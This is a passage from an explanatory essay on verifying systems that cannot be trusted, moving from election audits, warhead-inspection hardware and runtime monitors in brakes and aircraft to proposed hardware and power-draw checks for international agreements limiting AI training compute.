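The rate of one in 100,000 hours is a guess, and a real assessor would also have to guess. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, but point out that even crude ones change the assessment. In this example, improving the calculated failure rate barely helps.

A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps much more. If each argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is 0.25%. But engineers rarely have two fully independent arguments. A proof and a set of tests may both rely on the same specification, and if the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the specification is wrong, the chance that both arguments are unsound is at least 1%.

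### Checking the outcome instead of the machine

Some systems can be designed so that people don't have to trust their software. Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed this for elections, in a draft for the committee developing technical guidelines for American voting systems. They call a voting system software-independent if an undetected error or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Rivest later published the definition in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (2008).

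Paper ballots with optical scanners meet this definition. *Software Independence*, by the voting-system maker VotingWorks, explains that voters using its system mark paper ballots by hand, so officials can discover altered scanner software by comparing the results with the paper. This protection depends on someone making the comparison. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine a random sample of ballots large enough to limit the chance of confirming a wrong result. If that limit is 5% and the machines have named the wrong winner, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the mistake.

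Suppose there are two candidates and the machines report 55% of the votes for one and 45% for the other, a margin of 10%. One common kind of audit, called ballot polling, works like this:

1. The officials start with a score of 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random and read it by eye. If it is for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1. If it is for the loser, they multiply by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.
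3. They repeat this until the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% limit, and then confirm the result.
4. If the score stays too low, they eventually count every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the election.

If the machines are wrong and the election was really a tie, half of the ballots multiply the score by 1.1 and half by 0.9, so on average it stays the same. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and has at most one chance in 20 of ever reaching £20. If the reported winner lost, the chance is even smaller, so the 5% limit holds in both cases.

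If the machines are right, each ballot adds 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.005, to the logarithm of the score on average. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, which is about 3, so the officials need about 3 / 0.005 = 600 ballots on average.

| Reported margin | Average number of ballots (5% limit) |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 150 |
| 10% | 600 |
| 2% | 15,000 |
| 1% | 60,000 |

For large elections, these numbers hardly depend on how many people voted. They rise steeply as the margin shrinks. In the 2020 presidential election, Georgia's margin was so small that officials counted all five million ballots by hand.

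Officials need to check far fewer ballots if they can match each one to the scanner's record of it. Changing one vote from the loser to the winner moves the margin by two votes, so if a reported 10% lead is false, at least 5% of the records must be wrong. By the same rule as for failure-free testing, checking about 3/0.05 = 60 ballots would then give a 95% chance of finding a wrong record.

The audit still requires some trust, but in the paper ballots and the people who must guard them between the vote and the audit. The sample must also be random, which officials can arrange by rolling dice in public.

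Checking paper ballots works for elections because officials have time to do it before the winner takes office. A braking command takes effect immediately, so no one can check it first. Thousands of misread ballots may not change the result of an election with a 10% margin, but a single missed braking command can kill someone. Testing the brakes 600 times without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that they fail less than about once in 200 attempts.

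Outcome checks suit safety-critical work when there is time to do them. For example, hospital staff can recalculate a radiation dose with a separate program before they irradiate a tumour.

### Parts simple enough to inspect

If people cannot check a machine's result, they can try to build the machine from parts they can check completely. Researchers on nuclear disarmament have tried this. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. Radiation measurements can confirm this, but they also reveal secrets about the warhead's design, so the owner won't let the inspector see them. The two sides therefore need a device that takes the measurements and shows only a green or red light.

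Neither side has much reason to trust a device the other built. The inspector's device could secretly record the measurements. As the physicist Alexander Glaser told Princeton Engineering (2019), a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green whenever it likes. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost 30 years of research had produced no widely accepted system, because it is so hard to show that complex electronics contain no hidden switches.

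Kütt and Glaser's prototype for warhead inspections uses a 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers. It has only about 3,500 transistors, and they give its feature size as 8 micrometres, large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. A modern AI chip has tens of millions of times as many. The 6502's age also helps, because its designers could not have planned a back door for an inspection that nobody had thought of yet.

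A government could manufacture altered chips with 1970s markings, so the age of the design does not rule out a recent forgery. The two sides can check for this by opening a random sample of the chips and comparing every transistor with published photographs, which is practical for a chip this simple. They also have to check the radiation detector, the memory and everything else in the device.

Even a perfect device may need a reference item to compare the warhead with. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes an earlier prototype that used template matching, which compares an object's radiation with that of the reference item. If the owner supplied a fake as the reference, other fakes would match it. The inspector could reduce this risk by taking the reference from a randomly chosen missile in service, since the owner would not want to arm those missiles with fakes.

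An auditor could completely understand a chip as simple as the 6502. Such a chip is far too slow to recognise pedestrians in a camera image, but it could compare the pressure in a brake line with the position of the pedal.

### Simple monitors and different suppliers

A runtime monitor is a small program or circuit that checks the output of a complex one and overrides it if it looks dangerous. If the main brake controller releases the brakes while the driver is pressing the pedal, the monitor can apply them. Like the simple backup at Sizewell B, the monitor may be small enough to prove correct, in which case the auditor needs much less confidence in the controller.

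A monitor must recognise danger without becoming as complex as the system it watches. *Certified Control*, the proposal for self-driving cars, leaves most of the work to the car's main computer, which must present evidence that the road is clear before the car drives on, such as a selection of laser measurements that reach far enough ahead. The monitor only checks this evidence. Proof checkers benefit from the same division of work.

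The monitor and the controller can still fail from a common cause, such as a shared sensor, power supply or mistaken requirement. A monitor on MCAS that read the same faulty sensor would also have indicated that the nose was too high. Engineers sometimes allow for common causes by estimating what share of one channel's failures will also affect the other. If each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours and 2% of those failures affect both, the two will fail together at least once in 5 million hours on average, no matter how rarely independent faults coincide. A monitor also adds a danger, since a false alarm could stop a car in fast traffic.

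Using chips from different suppliers makes shared hardware faults less likely. Each of the three main flight computers on a Boeing 777 contains three different processors, from AMD, Intel and Motorola, which run the same program translated by three different compilers. A fault like the Pentium's, or a back door in one company's chip, would affect only one of the three processors, and the other two could outvote it. But a mistake in the program itself would affect all three.

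Two competing microcontrollers may also contain the same licensed processor core or come from the same foundry, and the supply chain can obscure this. An auditor should therefore ask about the core and the foundry before giving credit for diversity.

### Agreements on AI computing

Researchers have begun to combine these methods for agreements between rival governments on AI development. Nolan (2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories believe these tools do not exist yet, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

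To enforce a limit on training AI models, one government would have to confirm what thousands of chips are doing inside another's data centres. The inspecting government may trust neither the owner of the chips nor the companies that designed and made them. It also can't examine every chip because, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. Destroying a random sample would not help if a single altered chip could give an attacker access to a whole group of chips.

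Ilhan, Withers and colleagues conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage.

AI chips could report on themselves using security features like those behind remote attestation, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that current features could withstand a determined government. They cite 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies alone. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

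Most of the proposals therefore put the checking into separate devices. These don't need to be fast enough to train AI, so the two sides can build them with older manufacturing methods that are easier to inspect, much as Kütt and Glaser did. Baker and colleagues want the designs to be as simple as possible, public and identical for both sides. The side under inspection would scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample to check for hidden functions that allow spying or sabotage. The inspectors could run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers, which would expose a back door unless the suppliers had coordinated.

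*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design closer to a runtime monitor, in which a tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor". This processor could confirm how the chip is being used and, optionally, enforce rules. The design moves the trust to the enclosure and the smaller processor. Baker and colleagues list suitable tamper-proof enclosures among the things engineers still have to develop.

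*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) proposes a design that needs no processor trusted by both the data centre's owner and the inspectors. A device on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world hashes all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes.

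The device also needs random numbers that neither side can control. Each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal and combine the numbers, and the result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

The inspectors can later pick some of the hashes and demand proof that the data behind them match the work the owner declared. As in an election audit, a random sample is enough. Checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreported one in 1,000. A separate facility would check the data, so the inspectors would not see them.

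Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the whole design on real hardware. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also assumes that the data centre has no other connection to the outside world, which inspectors would have to ensure by watching the building. Finally, repeating an AI model's calculation can give a slightly different output even if the owner is honest.

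Inspectors could also measure the electricity that the chips use, which does not require trusting the chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from an AI chip and fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways, but a real operator might use a disguise that Kimpson did not test. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated how much computation an operator could hide in the worst case, and concluded that power measurements alone set only a weak limit. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also rerun the declared work under known conditions.

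Inspectors need trustworthy computers to repeat that work, so they again face the problem of untrusted chips. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it is unclear what would give both sides confidence in such a centre's hardware, and that finding out could take years of collaboration. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so it can trust the results, while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building so it can protect its secrets.

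Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make rules about data centres verifiable. Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, but they expect that cheats will be able to get around the technical methods until these have had much more research and testing. In the meantime, they suggest protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, which requires little preparation but may not work if everyone who knows about the cheating is loyal. Inspectors can also visit data centres now, as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, and the strictest level of auditing that researchers have defined, which includes destroying sample chips, is not yet feasible.

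Some engineers have started to test monitoring equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot system that monitors the network connections of a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of their calculations. Lucid Computing, a startup, has installed monitoring equipment on other racks for a government-funded team to attack. The attackers have the final say over the test plan, and they publish the results even when a method fails.
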